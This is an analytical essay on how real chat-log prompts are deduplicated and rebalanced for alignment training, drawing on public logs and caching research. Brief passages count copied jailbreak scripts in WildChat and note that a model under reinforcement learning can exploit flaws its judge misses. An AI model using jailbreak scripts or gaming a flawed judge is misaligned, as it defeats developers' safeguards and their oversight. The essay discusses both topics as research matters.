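# Deduplicating, Clustering and Rebalancing Real User Prompts for Alignment Training

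## Real chat logs and the prompts that dominate them

A chat model is a language model trained to answer people's messages. Developers first train it to predict a very large body of text, then train it further on a much smaller amount of material so that it follows instructions and avoids harmful answers. This later stage, called alignment training, uses prompts, the messages that users write to the model. Developers can pay people to write prompts or generate them with another model, but a company that already runs a chatbot can also take them from its log, the stored record of users' conversations with the chatbot. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note in *ShareChat* that commercial systems typically undergo continuous fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on conversation logs and human feedback.

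In real chat logs, a few kinds of prompt (the head) make up most of the traffic, and a great many other kinds (the tail) each occur rarely. Some of the head consists of popular tasks, and some of it is the same text sent thousands of times, often by a program. A developer who trains on an unmodified log therefore trains mostly on the head. To avoid this, developers deduplicate the log (remove repeated prompts), cluster it (group prompts by similarity) and rebalance it (change how much each group counts). Each step requires judging which prompts matter. This is hardest in the tail, which contains both idle questions and messages to which a bad answer could do serious harm.

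### From a log to a prompt set

A prompt set is the selection of prompts, from a log or elsewhere, that a developer uses for one stage of training. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) give an unusually complete account of turning a chat log into usable data. They wanted to train a model that imitates users, but preparing a prompt set for an assistant involves much the same steps. They began with 837,989 conversations from WildChat, a public log of people talking to OpenAI's GPT models. Removing conversations with identical content left 826,319, and keeping only those in English left 474,405. They then dropped every conversation whose opening message contained a seven-word sequence that appeared more than 100 times across the corpus, which left 301,396. Finally, they split the remainder by user into training,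 validation and test sets, so that each person's conversations appeared in only one set.

The language filter made the largest cut in that sequence, removing about 352,000 conversations, while the filter on repeated phrases removed 173,000. Routine filtering can change the mix of prompts as much as deliberate rebalancing. Length limits have a similar effect. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses a WildChat sample for experiments on models' explanations of their own behaviour, and restricts it to transcripts of between 400 and 8,000 characters. That rule will drop many bare greetings and short factual questions before any deduplication.

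A chat log contains both prompts and answers, and a developer can use either without the other. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used both to fine-tune two versions of a small model, Llama2-7B. They trained the first on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, and the second on 39,000 conversations in which users had voted for an open model's answer. On MT-Bench, which GPT-4 grades, the first version scored 6.03 and the second 5.86. Vicuna-7B, trained on conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share, scored 6.17 after fine-tuning on more than ten times as much text. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the log's prompts were about as good as those used to train Vicuna and that the open models' answers were the weak part. They suggested selecting prompts from the whole log and generating new answers for them. The two subsets differed in prompts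 as well as answers, so the comparison does not isolate the cause of the difference in scores. The models are also long out of date, though the advice to treat prompts and answers separately is less dated.

### What prompts do in the three training stages

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to reproduce chosen answers to prompts. Each example consists of a prompt and an answer, and training adjusts the model so that the answer becomes more probable given the prompt. Suppose group $k$ supplies $n_k$ of the $N$ examples, and $L_k$ is the model's average error on that group. If every example counts equally, training reduces

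$$L=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,L_k .$$

The fraction $n_k/N$ is the group's weight, which equals its share of the prompt set unless developers change it. (Where they average over words instead of examples, groups with long answers weigh more.) A template that fills a fifth of the set thus gets a fifth of the weight, even if the model learns little from its ten-thousandth copy. Heavy repetition does not necessarily ruin a model. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on the raw, uncurated log, and the model scored 6.35 on MT-Bench, against 6.13 for Vicuna and 6.26 for Meta's own chat version of Llama-2. They did not train on a deduplicated version for comparison, so it is unclear how much better a cleaned log would have done.

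A reward model is a model trained on people's comparisons of answers so that it can score new ones. Here the prompt is the setting for a comparison: a person sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better. In the usual formulation, the reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and training raises the probability it assigns to the person's choice,

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}} .$$

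The formula uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt. If nobody has compared answers to a kind of prompt, the reward model can only extrapolate from other kinds. Comparisons also take people's time, and a prompt set full of near-copies uses much of that time on one question. At this stage, developers can choose a different mix of prompts from the one in a log. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026) describes how Anthropic collected HH-RLHF, an early public set of comparisons. Paid workers held open-ended conversations under one set of instructions, and under another they tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the more harmful of each pair. The second task produced many prompts of a kind that might be rare in ordinary traffic.

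Reinforcement learning uses only the prompts from a chat log, so a log from a weak chatbot can still help to train a strong one. The model writes its own answer, a reward model or some other judge scores it, and training adjusts the model towards answers that score higher. In the experiments of Suh, Raj and colleagues, for example, a real user's opening message started each practice conversation, a simulated user wrote the later messages, and a language model judged the assistant against a list of criteria. The mix of prompts determines what the model practises, since it attempts a common prompt many times and may see a rare one once or never. If the judge misses a flaw in answers to a common kind of prompt, the model gets many more chances to find and exploit that mistake.

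### WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and Arena

Companies that run large chatbots seldom publish their logs, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to competitive concerns. Most of what outsiders know about the skew of real prompts therefore comes from three free services that researchers set up.

For WildChat, Zhao and colleagues put two chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, one running on GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other on GPT-4. Anyone who agreed that their conversations might be published could use them free and without an account. Between April 2023 and May 2024 the service collected just over a million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. English made up 53% of the turns, where a turn is one message and its reply. The researchers ran a classifier over a sample of 1,000 conversations. Among opening messages in English, 61.9% asked for help with writing or for creative writing, 13.6% for analysis or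 an explanation of a decision, 6.7% for code, 6.3% for facts and 6.1% for mathematical reasoning. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, extends the collection to July 2025.

LMSYS-Chat-1M holds a million conversations with 25 models, collected from about 210,000 IP addresses between April and August 2023. Zheng and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the users' messages from 100,000 English conversations into 20 clusters, and they report that most of the questions were about coding and software. The two logs cover overlapping months and similar numbers of users, but they differ sharply in how much programming they contain. Some of the difference may come from method, since one team classified opening messages and the other clustered all messages. Even so, the difference is large enough that neither log can be treated as representative of what people in general ask a chatbot.

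Many of those conversations came through Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website that sends a user's prompt to two anonymous models and has the user vote for the better answer. Each comparison is called a battle. Arena collects prompts together with preferences, which reward-model training needs. A later public release contains 135,634 votes from April to July 2025.

### How much of a log repeats

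In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) counted seven-word sequences in users' opening messages in the WildChat log and inspected the most common ones by hand. Several came from templates, fixed texts that recur many times with a few changing parts, or slots. One template appeared in as many as 81,196 conversations. Removing near-duplicates, prompts so similar that a pipeline treats them as one, cut the English part of the log by about 20%, from 478,498 conversations to 384,336.

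If the template count of 81,196 covers only English conversations, that one template made up 17% of the 478,498 conversations in English WildChat. Naous and colleagues do not state whether it does. It could, since they removed 94,162 conversations in all, but if the count includes other languages, the template's share of the English log is smaller.

Other teams have removed duplicates from WildChat with quite different results. Suh, Raj and colleagues' seven-word filter removed 36% of the English conversations, while Naous and colleagues removed 20% from almost the same starting number. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) reports a 47% reduction, from about 990,000 conversations in all languages to about 520,000, using a standard technique for estimating how much two texts overlap. The seven-word filter also removes prompts that merely share a common seven-word phrase, and it doesn't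 keep one copy of what it removes. These percentages therefore depend on the rule as well as the log, and the next section discusses what should count as a duplicate.

Exact copies explain little of this repetition. When Suh, Raj and colleagues removed word-for-word identical conversations, the log shrank by only 1.4%. That test compares whole conversations, including the model's replies, so if two users send the same prompt and get differently worded replies, both conversations stay in the log. Most of the repetition appears only when one compares the prompts alone and allows for changes in the slots.

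Suh and Chang have since applied the same procedure to seven datasets, which makes them easier to compare. They first removed conversations whose user messages were exact duplicates, then those whose openings contained a seven-word sequence that appeared more than 100 times in the dataset, and finally texts that also appeared in another of the seven datasets. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

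| Dataset | English conversations | Left after filtering | Removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WildChat-4.8M | 1,672,053 | 225,212 | 87% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 766,545 | 415,087 | 46% |
| WildChat-1M | 473,246 | 285,771 | 40% |
| HH-RLHF (paid workers) | 168,805 | 145,740 | 14% |
| ShareGPT (conversations users shared) | 54,352 | 50,790 | 7% |
| Arena, 2025 votes | 60,810 | 57,184 | 6% |
| ShareChat (publicly shared links) | 79,453 | 75,254 | 5% |

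Because of the third step, none of these figures measures repetition alone. The figure for WildChat-4.8M is the most misleading, because that release contains much of the earlier one and Suh and Chang discarded the overlap. In earlier work, Suh, Raj and colleagues removed the overlap and the exact copies first, and their phrase filter still cut the English part of WildChat-4.8M from 1,016,665 conversations to 247,830, or by 76%. Arena's low figure hides people who ask the same thing repeatedly, because Suh and Chang kept only one Arena conversation per session. A threshold of 100 occurrences also tends to remove a larger share of a large dataset than of a small one, because a common phrase is more likely to reach 100 in a million conversations than in fifty thousand. Even so, the logs of free, open chat services lost between two fifths and nine tenths of their English conversations, while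 the collections that depended on people sharing their conversations lost less than a tenth.

The newer WildChat release is worse than the older one because of its later data. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found huge spikes in daily conversations and analyzed only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of this activity, which they regard as non-conversational. They also excluded IP addresses that looked like shared networks because they had an implausible number of countries, regions or languages, or more than 161 conversations. This removed 3,099 addresses and 677,000 conversations, an average of more than 200 per address.

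Arena's own study, *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination*, found much less repetition in 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. Arena turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to those of texts with similar meanings, and counted two prompts as duplicates when the similarity of their embeddings passed a chosen threshold. On a typical day, about 75% of prompts had no duplicate from any earlier day. Greetings in various languages made up 2.1% of the data.

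The 75% leaves out repeats within a single day, which are common. The page also gives a figure that includes them, 65%, but it is unreliable because the page first describes it as the share of prompts that had been seen before and a few lines later as the share that were unique. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Arena's rankings, interprets similar data less favorably. It reports that duplication is generally high within a month and substantial from one month to the next, so a developer could tune a model to questions that are likely to come back. The two accounts differ more in emphasis than in fact. If a quarter of each day's prompts resemble older ones, there are still plenty of new questions for a test, but a training set will also contain many repeats.

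### Where the repeats come from

Templates account for the largest counts, and researchers disagree somewhat about who sends them. *Would this change your answer?* attributes WildChat's families of near-identical prompts to automated senders, such as bots that request image generation or label data. Zheng and colleagues found that two of their 20 clusters were full of samples with the same template, and thought that scripts might have submitted them in batches. Suh, Raj and colleagues instead describe formulaic queries that users copy and paste. Both surely happen, and they are hard to tell apart in a log without accounts. No one has published the share of either log that scripts produced. The senders of the text that recurred 81,196 times are unknown.

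Copied jailbreaks are better documented. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to trick a model into producing something that its developers have trained it to refuse, and successful ones circulate on social media. Zhao and colleagues identified the seven most prominent in WildChat and counted 9,845 occurrences, which is under 1% of the log even if every occurrence was a separate conversation. A script named "Narotica" appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users, about 18 uses each, while "Do Anything Now" appeared 2,337 times from 531 users. Moderation software flagged the chatbot's response to Narotica as toxic 62% of the time, and to Do Anything Now only 16% of the time. Some developers cap each user's contribution as well as each template's, partly because a heavily copied prompt can come from a few persistent users or from many people.

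Retries, test questions and greetings make up most of the duplicates that Arena describes. People often send a prompt, vote, and then send the same prompt to a new pair of models. Arena attributes 60% of the repeats to the user who sent the original prompt, though this number comes from the same muddled passage as the 65%. The site encourages retries because its purpose is to compare models, and a chatbot with a single model would presumably see fewer of them. Test questions are puzzles that language models are known for getting wrong, such as how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". Arena gives no overall share for them, but they come in bursts. In the week of 8 August 2024, when OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, so many people asked the strawberry question that the proportion of fresh prompts visibly fell.

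None of these studies measures how much of the traffic is homework. Teachers set the same exercise to a whole class, so the same question is likely to come from many students in slightly different wording. WildChat has examples that look like homework, including a request to put the equation of a circle into general form and show the working. The 6.1% of WildChat opening prompts that ask for mathematical reasoning is not a good estimate of homework's share, since a lot of homework is essay writing and many people ask about mathematics for other reasons.

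### Why a company's log may look different

ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by mid-2025, according to an OpenAI figure that Yan and colleagues cite. WildChat's first release drew on about 200,000 IP addresses over more than a year. There are good reasons to doubt that WildChat's users are representative of ChatGPT's, which makes the difference in scale matter more.

Zhao and colleagues expect that most WildChat users came from the IT community, and mention that links to the chatbot spread through particular Reddit forums. They worried that these users would inflate the number of coding questions, though coding made up only 6.7% of their own sample. Zheng and colleagues describe their users as mostly hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models.

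WildChat's free access without registration suits people who want to run scripts at no cost, as well as people with something to hide. Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) point out in *Trust No Bot* that the way WildChat collects data may give users an incentive to bring it sensitive or disallowed tasks. Moderation tools flagged 10.46% of user turns in the original log as toxic. The ordinary public versions omit flagged conversations (1.54 million in the case of WildChat-4.8M), so such material is overrepresented in the full logs and artificially scarce in the public versions.

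Yan and colleagues also object that people who have just agreed to let researchers publish their words may behave better than they would in private. Their own dataset, ShareChat, avoids this problem because it consists of conversations that users of five commercial chatbots made public only afterwards. But Suh and Chang observe that this introduces another problem, because people choose which conversations to share and some share far more than others. Hardly anyone shares a greeting or a request they have already made many times. This probably explains much of the low repetition in the shared collections, which is therefore poor evidence that commercial traffic contains little repetition.

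Suh and Chang trained classifiers to guess which of the seven datasets a conversation came from, using only the user's messages, with duplicates and templates filtered out. The classifiers were right 53% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. For pairs of datasets, matching on topic, task, style of follow-up and length lowered accuracy by only three to six percentage points. So even two logs with the same mix of topics contain recognisably different prompts. The same paper cites a rare comparison with a commercial product, in which Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat-4.8M's users tended to be more engaged than those of Microsoft's Bing Copilot.

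Public logs could overstate or understate how much repetition a developer will find in its own logs. A company that requires accounts and limits their use can stop many of the scripts that flooded WildChat. But if its log also includes requests sent automatically by other firms' software, templated prompts could make up an even larger share than they do in WildChat. The public logs are good evidence that head prompts can dominate a collection, but they don't reliably indicate how large a share those prompts will make up in a particular developer's log.

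### An invented log of 100,000 prompts

The small log below is an invented example to make the later arithmetic easier to follow. Its numbers are round for convenience and are not estimates of real traffic.

| Kind of prompt (invented log) | Prompts | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Uses of one image-prompt template | 30,000 | 30% |
| Homework questions | 20,000 | 20% |
| Coding requests | 15,000 | 15% |
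| Greetings | 5,000 | 5% |
| Copies of one jailbreak script | 2,000 | 2% |
| Other prompts | 27,900 | 27.9% |
| Disclosures of suicidal thoughts | 100 | 0.1% |
| Total | 100,000 | 100% |

The image-prompt template asks the model to write a description for an image generator, with slots for the subject and the artistic style. It makes up 30% of the invented log, a larger share than the WildChat counts support for any single template. The log also has more than twice Arena's proportion of greetings. The 20,000 homework questions repeat more loosely, with many students asking about the same exercises in their own words. The coding requests belong to one popular task but differ in substance. A developer who treats all three groups as "the head" and cuts them equally will lose very different amounts of information from each.

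The 100 disclosures are the smallest group and have the highest stakes, because a bad answer to one can do the most harm. A careless reply to someone thinking of suicide may contribute to a death, whereas a clumsy image description wastes a minute of the user's time. If a developer draws 1,000 prompts at random from the invented log for people to compare answers on, about 300 will come from the image template and, on average, one will be a disclosure. The chance that the sample contains no disclosures is about 37%.

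## What counts as a duplicate prompt

The invented log contains 20,000 homework questions, but how many of them are different depends on when two prompts count as the same. A developer could count distinct texts, templates, meanings or aims and would get a different total each time. At least six relations between prompts are called "duplicate". The table illustrates each one by pairing the prompt "How do I get red wine out of a wool carpet?" with a second prompt.

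| Relation | Test | A partner for the wine prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Every character matches | The same sentence again |
| Nearly identical wording | The overlap in wording passes a stated threshold | "how do i get red wine out of a wool carpet pls" |
| Same template | The fixed text matches and the slots differ | "How do I get candle wax out of a cotton shirt?" |
| Same meaning | One prompt paraphrases or translates the other | "What removes a red wine stain from woollen carpeting?" |
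| Same intent | Both people want the same thing done | "Landlord coming tomorrow, merlot all over his wool carpet, help" |
| Same effect on training | Both prompts change the model in nearly the same way | Depends on the model and on the answers |

These relations don't form a single scale from strict to loose, because identical texts can express different intents and prompts with the same intent may share almost no words.

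### From identical text to shared intent

Identical text is the easiest kind of duplicate to check for, but a developer still has to choose which text to compare. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* compares whole conversations, which removed 330,778 of the 3,199,860 in WildChat-4.8M, or about 10%. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) compares opening messages and drops every conversation whose opening occurs word for word at least 50 times. This rule is meant to find mass-produced prompts, not to keep one copy of each prompt, so an opening that occurs 49 times stays in the data 49 times.

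Treating nearly identical wording as duplication requires a measure of similarity and a threshold. The same paper also drops a conversation if its first seven words open at least 50 conversations and its first twelve words open at least 15. The twelve-word condition is presumably there to avoid dropping conversations that only share a common opening. Many unrelated people will begin with "Can you help me write an essay", but few will use the same next five words.

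*Adopt ≠ Adapt* counts conversations as templated when at least 100 of them start with exactly the same 500 characters. The most frequent template in WildChat-4.8M occurs about 200,000 times, and the second most frequent is a harmless text that asks the model to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. This rule would miss the stain question and any template that is shorter than 500 characters or has a slot near its start.

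Two prompts built from the same template can need different answers, depending on what fills the slots. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) describes a system that tries to exploit cases where the answer changes predictably with the slot. A language model studies a cluster of similar prompts and their answers, then writes a program that produces the answer to the next prompt. Such a program could fill a name into a standard letter, but it would do badly on questions about removing stains, because wine and wax need different treatment. Raising the similarity threshold made clusters too small to learn from, while lowering it too far put unrelated prompts in one cluster, where the model found no consistent pattern.

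Sameness of meaning is harder to define. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a text as the product of a meaning and a surface form, which includes language, phrasing, formatting and capitalization. Two texts are semantic duplicates if they have the same meaning but different surface forms. The paper also treats meaning as layered, from broad topic to fine detail, so two texts can match at one layer and differ at the next. This layered view seems right for prompts. The wine prompt and the wax prompt are both about stains, and whether they count as duplicates depends on how much detail a developer cares about.

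The most practical test of shared intent comes from work on semantic caches, which store a chatbot's old answers and reuse them when a similar prompt arrives. *Efficient Prompt Caching via Embedding Similarity* (2024) defines the sameness of two prompts as the probability that one response can answer both, and warns that people and models label such pairs inconsistently. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) distinguishes similarity, which compares two prompts, from validity, which compares a stored answer with the new prompt, including its facts, constraints and instructions.

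Sometimes a response to one prompt is also valid for another, but not the reverse. Careful advice for a wool carpet will usually work for someone who just wrote "carpet", but general carpet advice might ruin wool. A developer who keeps only one prompt from such a pair loses much less by keeping the more specific one, because the vaguer one omits the constraint.

### Why similarity does not give clean groups

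To sort prompts into groups of duplicates, a developer needs a transitive matching rule, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A must match C. Matching on identical text is transitive, as is matching on the first 500 characters, but matching on similarity above a threshold is not.

Consider three prompts of seven words each:

- A: "How do I change my car tyre?"
- B: "How do I change my car insurance?"
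- C: "How do I change my health insurance?"

Suppose two prompts count as near-duplicates if they differ in at most one word. A and B differ only in the last word, and B and C differ only in the sixth, so both pairs pass. A and C differ in two words, so they fail. What a developer keeps now depends on an extra rule that has nothing to do with the definition:

- If every chain of matches forms a group, all three prompts go together and one survives. Should that be A, the set contains nothing about insurance.
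- If every pair within a group must match, B can join A or C but not both, and the choice is arbitrary.
- If the pipeline reads prompts in order and drops any that match one it has already kept, the order A, B, C leaves A and C. The order B, A, C leaves only B.

Embeddings have the same problem. Cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two embeddings point in the same direction, is 0.94 for embeddings 20 degrees apart and 0.77 for embeddings 40 degrees apart. With a threshold of 0.9, two steps of 20 degrees are enough to break transitivity. More generally, if two prompts each have a cosine similarity of $c$ to a third, their similarity to each other can be as low as

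$$2c^2-1 ,$$

which is 0.62 for $c=0.9$ and about 0.81 for $c=0.95$. A stricter threshold shortens each step, but a chain with more steps can still lead just as far. Homework is particularly prone to this, since hundreds of students' wordings can fill the space between one exercise and the next.

### One word apart

"Can I take ibuprofen with paracetamol?" and "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" differ in one word. Most healthy adults can take the first pair together, but ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner, can cause serious bleeding. The prompts share a template and probably have similar embeddings, but they differ in meaning, and following the answer to the first could injure someone who asked the second. If a filter keeps only the paracetamol question, the model practices reassuring people but not warning them.

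Longer prompts make the problem worse. Suppose someone writes 306 words about their medical history and another person sends the same text with one drug changed. The first prompt contains 300 overlapping seven-word sequences, and the change affects at most seven of them, so the two prompts share at least 95% of their distinct sequences (293 of 307). A seven-word prompt with one word changed shares no sequences with the original. A measure based on shared sequences will therefore separate many harmless variants of short questions and merge long prompts that differ in the word that matters most.

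No threshold can fix this if the wrong pairs score higher than the right ones. *Similarity Is Not Validity* gives the argument in a line. Let $k$ be a stored prompt, $q^+$ a new prompt that its answer satisfies and $q^-$ one that it doesn't. If

$$\cos(k,q^-)\ \ge\ \cos(k,q^+),$$

where the cosine is between the embeddings, then every threshold that admits $q^+$ also admits $q^-$. An added constraint often produces exactly this pattern, because it changes the required answer and barely moves the embedding, whereas an innocent paraphrase may move it further.

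Cache researchers have found that such pairs are common. *vCache* (2025) reports that the similarity scores of correct and incorrect matches overlap heavily, so a fixed threshold is either unreliable or so high that it finds few matches. *InstCache* (2024) tested an existing cache program on English WildChat prompts. With a small embedding model, the program returned a match for 22.00% of prompts at a threshold of 0.9 and for 17.68% at 0.95. After having a language model judge matched pairs, the researchers concluded that matched prompts were not reliably equivalent. A larger or newer embedding model might do better, but the ordering problem is not specific to one model.

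A threshold that works on one set of questions can also fail on another. *KGCache* (2026) compares the entities relevant to matched questions in two standard collections. In one, the entities agreed completely until the threshold fell to 0.90, while in the other they disagreed somewhat at every threshold that produced matches. *SemanticALLI* (2026) describes a cache for business prompts that could seldom reuse an earlier interpretation of a request, partly because similar prompts can differ in one critical name.

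Schroeder, Desai and colleagues instead learn a separate threshold for each stored prompt. A developer who applied this to a prompt set could require a much closer match for questions about medicines than for greetings. But learning the thresholds requires finding out which matches are wrong. Users may complain when a bad match in a cache gives them the wrong answer, but no one is likely to notice when a bad match in a deduplication pipeline deletes a prompt.

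### The same words in different circumstances

When training on later turns, the natural unit to compare is the whole conversation up to that point, because that is what the model receives. Comparing only the last messages would treat some prompts as identical even though they need completely different answers. For example, "How many should I take?" is a routine question in a conversation about vitamin tablets, but it needs a very different answer if the person has just written that they want to die.

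Comparing first messages avoids some of this trouble, because no conversation precedes them. But *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* found that many people paste an earlier exchange, with speaker labels, into their first message.

Under Kazdan and colleagues' definition, an English question and its German translation are semantic duplicates. But one answer will not serve both people unless they both read its language, and sometimes the content has to differ too. Someone who asks in German how to dispute a rent increase probably needs an answer based on German law. If a pipeline merges translations and keeps whichever version came first, it will usually discard the non-English version when the log is mostly English. The remaining set would cover the same meanings but contain much less evidence of how people express them.

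A child and an anaesthetist might both type "How does anaesthesia work?" and want very different answers. With no earlier conversation, the two prompts are identical unless the log records something about the users. The model can't tell them apart, so keeping both doesn't teach it to recognise children. The copies still help the developer work out what a good answer would be, because a single copy would reflect only one user's needs. If some users follow up with "simpler please" and others ask about receptor types, the developer learns that an answer should suit a mixed audience or begin by asking who it is for.

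### Whether copies have the same effect on training

All the tests so far compare prompts without measuring their effect on a model. Kazdan and colleagues instead ask whether training on two texts moves a model's parameters in the same direction. Their work concerns pretraining, the stage before alignment training.

They took 1,000 texts from a deduplicated collection of educational web pages and altered each by randomly replacing characters with a probability of 5%, deleting words at the same rate, capitalising every other letter, or translating the text into Chinese, French or German. For each text they computed the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that training on it would make to the model's parameters. They then compared each original's gradient with that of its altered version, using pairs of unrelated English texts as a baseline.

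In weaker models, several kinds of altered copy were no more similar to their originals than unrelated texts were. Language and capitalisation dominated the gradient. In more capable models, altered copies were consistently closer to their originals than unrelated texts, and larger models reached this point in fewer training steps. The researchers accordingly define duplicates relative to a model. Two texts $x$ and $x'$ are effective duplicates for a model with parameters $\theta$ if

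$$\cos\bigl(g(x;\theta),\,g(x';\theta)\bigr)\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon ,$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $\varepsilon$ is a chosen tolerance. A prompt set could therefore contain 50,000 different prompts for a small model and far fewer for its successor. This relation is no more transitive than any other similarity threshold.

The paper also estimates how much distinct training material a repetitive set provides. Suppose there are $n$ texts with $K$ equally common meanings, and let $\rho$ be the share of the variation in gradients that comes from meaning rather than surface form. The texts are then worth about

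$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+\rho\,(n-1)/K}$$

independent ones. As an illustration, suppose the 20,000 homework questions in the invented log came from 200 exercises, each equally common. If $\rho$ were 0.1, they would be worth about 1,818 independent questions, and if it were 0.5, about 392. The formula assumes that texts with different meanings have nothing in common, which is plainly false of exercises from the same algebra course, and Kazdan and colleagues derived it for web documents. It does show how a modest rise in $\rho$ can shrink a repetitive set.

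The researchers also embedded about 190 million documents and found that, in very large collections, each document's nearest neighbour was much closer than the trend in smaller samples predicted. In a collection of model-written text, distances departed from the trend at about a tenth of the size. In another experiment, they trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on pools of between 100,000 and 100 million unique documents, drawing at random so that documents recurred. Small pools did little harm to the smallest models, but the harm grew rapidly with model size.

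That last experiment used exact repeats because the team couldn't afford to train models large enough to recognise paraphrases. They describe exact repeats as a worst-case stand-in for paraphrases. Their evidence shows separately that paraphrases and translations produce increasingly similar gradients, and that exact repetition hurts larger models more. It is reasonable to infer that paraphrases will hurt large models in the same way, but they didn't test this.

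Some evidence points the other way. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found that memorisation depended much more on shared wording than on shared meaning. They planted artificial 100-token passages in training text, along with altered copies (a token is a word or piece of a word). They then measured how reliably an attacker could tell from the model's output probabilities that it had trained on a passage, and calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect. A copy with 10% of its tokens replaced counted as 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy in the models they quote, while a paraphrase counted as only 0.13 to 0.34, depending on which model wrote it. Even a copy with 15% of its tokens replaced at random, which badly damages the meaning, counted as 0.43.

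Both results can be true, because one team measured the direction of a training step and the other measured memorisation of a particular passage. A model could learn the same general lesson from two paraphrases without memorising the wording of either. Shilov and colleagues also used models with at most a few billion parameters, and say that larger models trained from scratch may behave differently.

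Neither team studied alignment training, where a prompt's effect is harder to separate from that of its answer. In supervised fine-tuning, two identical prompts with contradictory answers will train the model toward different responses, and two unrelated prompts answered with the same stock refusal may have similar effects. In reinforcement learning, the effect of a repeated prompt depends on the model's answer each time and on that answer's score. No one has yet measured, at the scale of a chat log, which prompts have the same effect on training when considered together with their answers.

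### When repetition carries information

Some repeats are evidence about the people who sent them. A single copy preserves the text, which may be the least informative part.

**Retries.** A user who sends the same prompt twice may be unhappy with the first answer, but they may also have lost their connection, want another variation on a picture, or be comparing models on Arena. A developer who keeps only one copy loses the evidence that the first answer may have failed. The loss is greater when the user changes the prompt slightly. Someone who asks for a summary and then asks again with "in plain English" has said what was wrong, but a filter for nearly identical wording may discard the second prompt and keep the first.

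Filters aimed at scripts can catch such people too. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) removed 5,777 accounts from WildChat as scripted, leaving 92,557 users. Under one of its conditions, an account counts as scripted if the same stretch of 120 characters occurs in at least eight of its messages. Many scripts will meet this condition, but so will a student who pastes the same essay into eight messages to ask for different improvements.

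If 500 people ask how to appeal a parking fine, the number shows demand for a good answer. Keeping only one copy makes the question look as if one person asked it once. A developer needs to count users as well as copies, because one person can account for many prompts. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* filters out conversations that mention four characters from one video game, because a single prolific user had generated so many of them. Those conversations may not have had matching texts, and their number mostly reflects that user's interests rather than wider demand.

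The same homework exercise can come from a student who wants the answer, one who wants to learn the method, or one who has a wrong result and wants to find the mistake. A teacher may also send it to check the marking scheme. These prompts look like near-duplicates because the exercise makes up most of their text, but one copy can't represent all these requests. If the surviving copy is the bare exercise, the training data won't show that anyone wanted to be taught, and a model that learns to print solutions will appear to satisfy everyone. If the surviving copy begins "I got 3, where did I go wrong?", training would push the model towards finding mistakes instead.

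A copied jailbreak usually has two separable parts, a reused script and the request a particular user has put inside it. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a test of safety filters, built its jailbreak prompts this way. It wrapped 720 plain requests, 620 harmful and 100 harmless, in various adversarial forms to produce 6,406 prompts, so many of them share the same request or the same kind of wrapping.

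A jailbreak script is often much longer than the request it carries. If the script runs to 500 words and the request to 15, any two prompts that use it share at least 97% of their words, so they will count as duplicates under nearly every measure of wording. Suppose the 2,000 jailbreak prompts in the invented log carried 400 different requests. Keeping one copy would preserve the script but lose 399 of those requests, possibly including the most dangerous. Matching on the request alone might keep a plainly worded version and discard the only example of a new script. A developer who can separate the two parts should count scripts and requests independently.

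### The case for treating all copies as redundant

In spite of these cases, there is a serious argument for keeping one copy of everything. Its premises are roughly these:

1. Copies of a prompt teach the model the same thing.
2. Once the model has learned it, further copies add little and may do harm.
3. The number of copies in a log is a poor guide to how much a prompt matters.
4. A pipeline can recognise copies well enough to remove them.

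If all four hold, keeping a single copy loses nothing of value, saves computation and spares people from repeatedly comparing answers to the same question. Naous and colleagues partly support this, saying that WildChat's recurring templates don't represent natural user interaction and could lower the quality of a model trained on them. A template that occurs 200,000 times probably doesn't fairly represent what people want.

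A model learns the same thing from two copies of a prompt, almost by definition, if the text, context and answer are all the same. This is not true when the same last message follows different conversations, and it is doubtful when prompts share a template but the words that fill its slots change the answer. The evidence on paraphrases is mixed, and all of it comes from training models to predict ordinary text.

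Repetition is more useful for hard prompts than for easy ones, because a model may need many attempts at a difficult proof before it produces an answer worth reinforcing. But developers choose how many attempts the model makes at each prompt, so I think they don't need duplicates in the file for reinforcement learning. The case for keeping only single copies is weaker for reward models, where several people's judgements of the same prompt show how much they disagree.

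Scripts and persistent individuals make raw counts misleading, but the counts can be corrected, for example by counting users instead of messages. The argument holds only if counts contain no useful information. The parking-fine question is a counterexample, and so is a sudden rise in questions about one medicine, which might follow a recall or a dangerous rumour.

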